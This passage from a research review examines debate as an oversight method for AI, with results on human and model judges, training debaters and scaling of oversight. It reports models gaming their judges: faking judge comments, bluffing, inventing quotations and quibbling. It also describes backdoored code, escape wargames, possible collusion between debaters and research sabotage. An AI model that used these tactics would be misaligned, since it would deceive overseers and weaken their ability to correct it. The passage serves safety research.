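A judge could match the critic by checking its objections or by copying its verdict. In a forum post about this research, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers suspect that judges mostly accept the critic's verdict without checking it. But the paper's review of the transcripts found that, in the three successful pairings, judges did some checking of their own in at least 91% of the correct verdicts they reached after a debate. With gpt-oss, which gained nothing from debate, the rate was 67–82% without a critic and 16–31% with one. That judge treated the critic's opinion as testimony to summarise. Copying does no harm as long as the critic reports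 honestly and knows more than the judge, but a critic that learns to win could mislead a judge that copies it at will.

Both sets of problems have answers a program can check. Elasky and colleagues think debate could also help with research proposals and experimental designs, where a critic might point out a hidden assumption, but they have not tested this.

### People who start out wrong

People reading an unfamiliar story have no prior opinion about it, but a utility manager may already be sure that the new disinfectant is safe. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) addressed this problem by comparing people's judgements of claims about COVID-19 before and after a debate or a consultancy. A larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), recruited 507 people online and chose ten scientific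 and technical subjects that few of them would know well. About half the participants began with a false belief about their subject, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

Each participant chose between two statements, for example about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. In the debate condition, participants then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain.

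The study has no expert score, but one can be estimated from Gemini 3 Flash, which answered 93% of the same questions correctly without debate. Debate closed about 32% of the gap if the debaters knew as much as Gemini 3 Flash, and 28% if they knew every answer. On either estimate, most of what the debaters knew about these questions did not reach the judges, although nobody had hidden anything from them and each question had only two possible answers.

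Even this improvement may overstate what the judges learned. The debate group started below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen to about 50% if everyone had become confused and guessed. That would account for a little over half of the improvement. Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related statement that the debate had not covered. These people were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

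Small groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when members voted after the debate, with votes weighted by confidence. Discussing the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

Models were less dependable judges. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose after debate from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also told models to hold true or false beliefs about the subject. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the assigned belief, raising its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% with true beliefs and lowering it from 13.1% to 8.1% with false ones. This result is hard to interpret because a model that keeps an assigned belief may simply be following its instructions.

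The results for panels of models are relevant to Irving's worry about systematic error. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models from different companies, they abandoned a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. A developer who wants several opinions on a disputed step would do better to ask different models than to ask one model several times.

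### Training debaters to win

Researchers in these experiments told the debaters to try to win, or selected their best attempts. Oversight by debate would also train the debaters on the judge's verdicts, which might teach them to find the truth or to trick the judge.

Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic, in 2023, and Samuel Arnesen and colleagues, in 2024, trained models to debate questions about stories the judge could not read. Michael, who worked on the second study, reports that the team first trained a better calibrated judge, because gullible judges had made consultancy look so bad. Debate was then the only method they tested in which judges became significantly more accurate as the models got better at winning. Recchia and colleagues report that the strongest baseline in the 2024 study was double consultancy, in which the judge hears from two consultants instead of one. Experiments that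 compare debate only with a single consultant may therefore overstate the value of the exchange between debaters.

Kenton and colleagues measured how debate affects the model it trains, using mathematics problems with known answers. The model's best accuracy was 72.6% when it trained on the verdicts of a weaker judge working alone, 74.7% when a critic also argued against each solution, and 77.3% when it trained on the correct answers. Debate closed 45% of the gap between training on the lone judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. This share measures improvement in the model being trained, not the judge, so it isn't comparable with the earlier ones. The two-point gain is small, but it lasted as training went on, whereas accuracy fell without a critic. That stability is valuable because developers can't tell when to stop training if nobody knows the right answers.

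Without a critic, the model learned to add comments that seemed to come from the judge to its own solutions. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. This did not happen with a critic. The critic often made good objections, such as that a solution had skipped a step, but it also learned to quibble over ambiguous wording. When the researchers weakened the judge by not letting it reason before answering, the critic bluffed, made up quotations and wrote in capital letters. Letting the model that wrote the solutions reply made the weakened judge more reliable, though that model also resorted to capitals and accusations.

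One of their side experiments comes closest to measuring whether a debater can pass on what it knows. The researchers first rewarded the critic for saying correctly whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this accurately. They then rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. The critic had great trouble convincing the judge, and the team suspected that the judge was too stubborn or too erratic to learn from. The result suggests that having an honest and knowledgeable debater isn't enough to get a judge to the correct verdict, even on problems with definite answers.

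The team concluded that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a similar 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, in which training with debate made the model's solutions more accurate even though the critic won verdicts with spurious objections.

### What happens as the gap grows

A judge who copes with a slightly stronger debater might fail against a much stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one player's rating is d points below another's, the weaker player should win with probability

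1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

A player who is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' replies. They had models play four games, each between an overseer and an adversary, and worked out how skill in each role depended on general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success at a general gap of 400 points |
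|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one player in a group who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after reading two debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that the adversary has hidden a flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company, in a story that a third model narrates | 9.4% |

These figures assume that developers bridge the gap in the best number of steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in some game against an adversary of equal general ability, and each point of general ability is worth one point of skill. Overseeing a model 400 points stronger in one step then succeeds half the time. With one intermediate model, each of the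 two steps has a 76% chance of success, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three intermediate models, the overall chance falls to 52%.

Debate did best because judges became more accurate as their ability increased, while the debaters' success hardly changed with theirs. Two equally strong debaters roughly cancel each other out. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped adversaries more than overseers, mainly because stronger adversaries were better at producing a flawed program that still worked.

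The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks beside the others, because a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time, while guessing is less likely to find a hidden flaw. Engels and colleagues also found that success falls further when the models at both ends of the gap are stronger. They assume that the two debaters oppose each other, but advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

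*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the sabotaged research that the debate-based safety case is meant to guard against. Models looked for subtle sabotage in the code behind AI safety research, a task that people do poorly. The study scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen sabotaged project as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

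Debate gave little or no benefit over a lone judge. Splitting the search among many agents, each looking for one kind of sabotage, raised the score by about 0.09, which means the detector would order about nine more pairs in every hundred correctly. That improvement is within the noise, so it may not be real. The work is at an early stage, but so far it shows no sign that the gains on puzzles and contest problems carry over to research.

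### How often a confident judge is wrong

An overseer could tolerate many of these errors if judges knew when they were right, because it could act only on the confident verdicts. Judges' confidence is somewhat informative. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, debate led to fewer errors than consultancy at every level of confidence. Carro and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 61% to 75% when they kept only the verdicts in which people's confidence was at least 85 out of 100, but this excluded nearly three quarters of the verdicts.

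Judges were still overconfident. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, when judges were at least 95% confident in their answer after a debate between people, they were right 88% of the time.

Other industries require much greater reliability. Engels and colleagues cite American rules that limit deaths to fewer than one per 100,000 hours of flight, and damage to a nuclear reactor's core to less than once in 10,000 years. The debate experiments are too small to show that debate is that reliable. Michael and colleagues ran 154 debates between people, and even if judges had got every one right, the true error rate could still have been about 2%.
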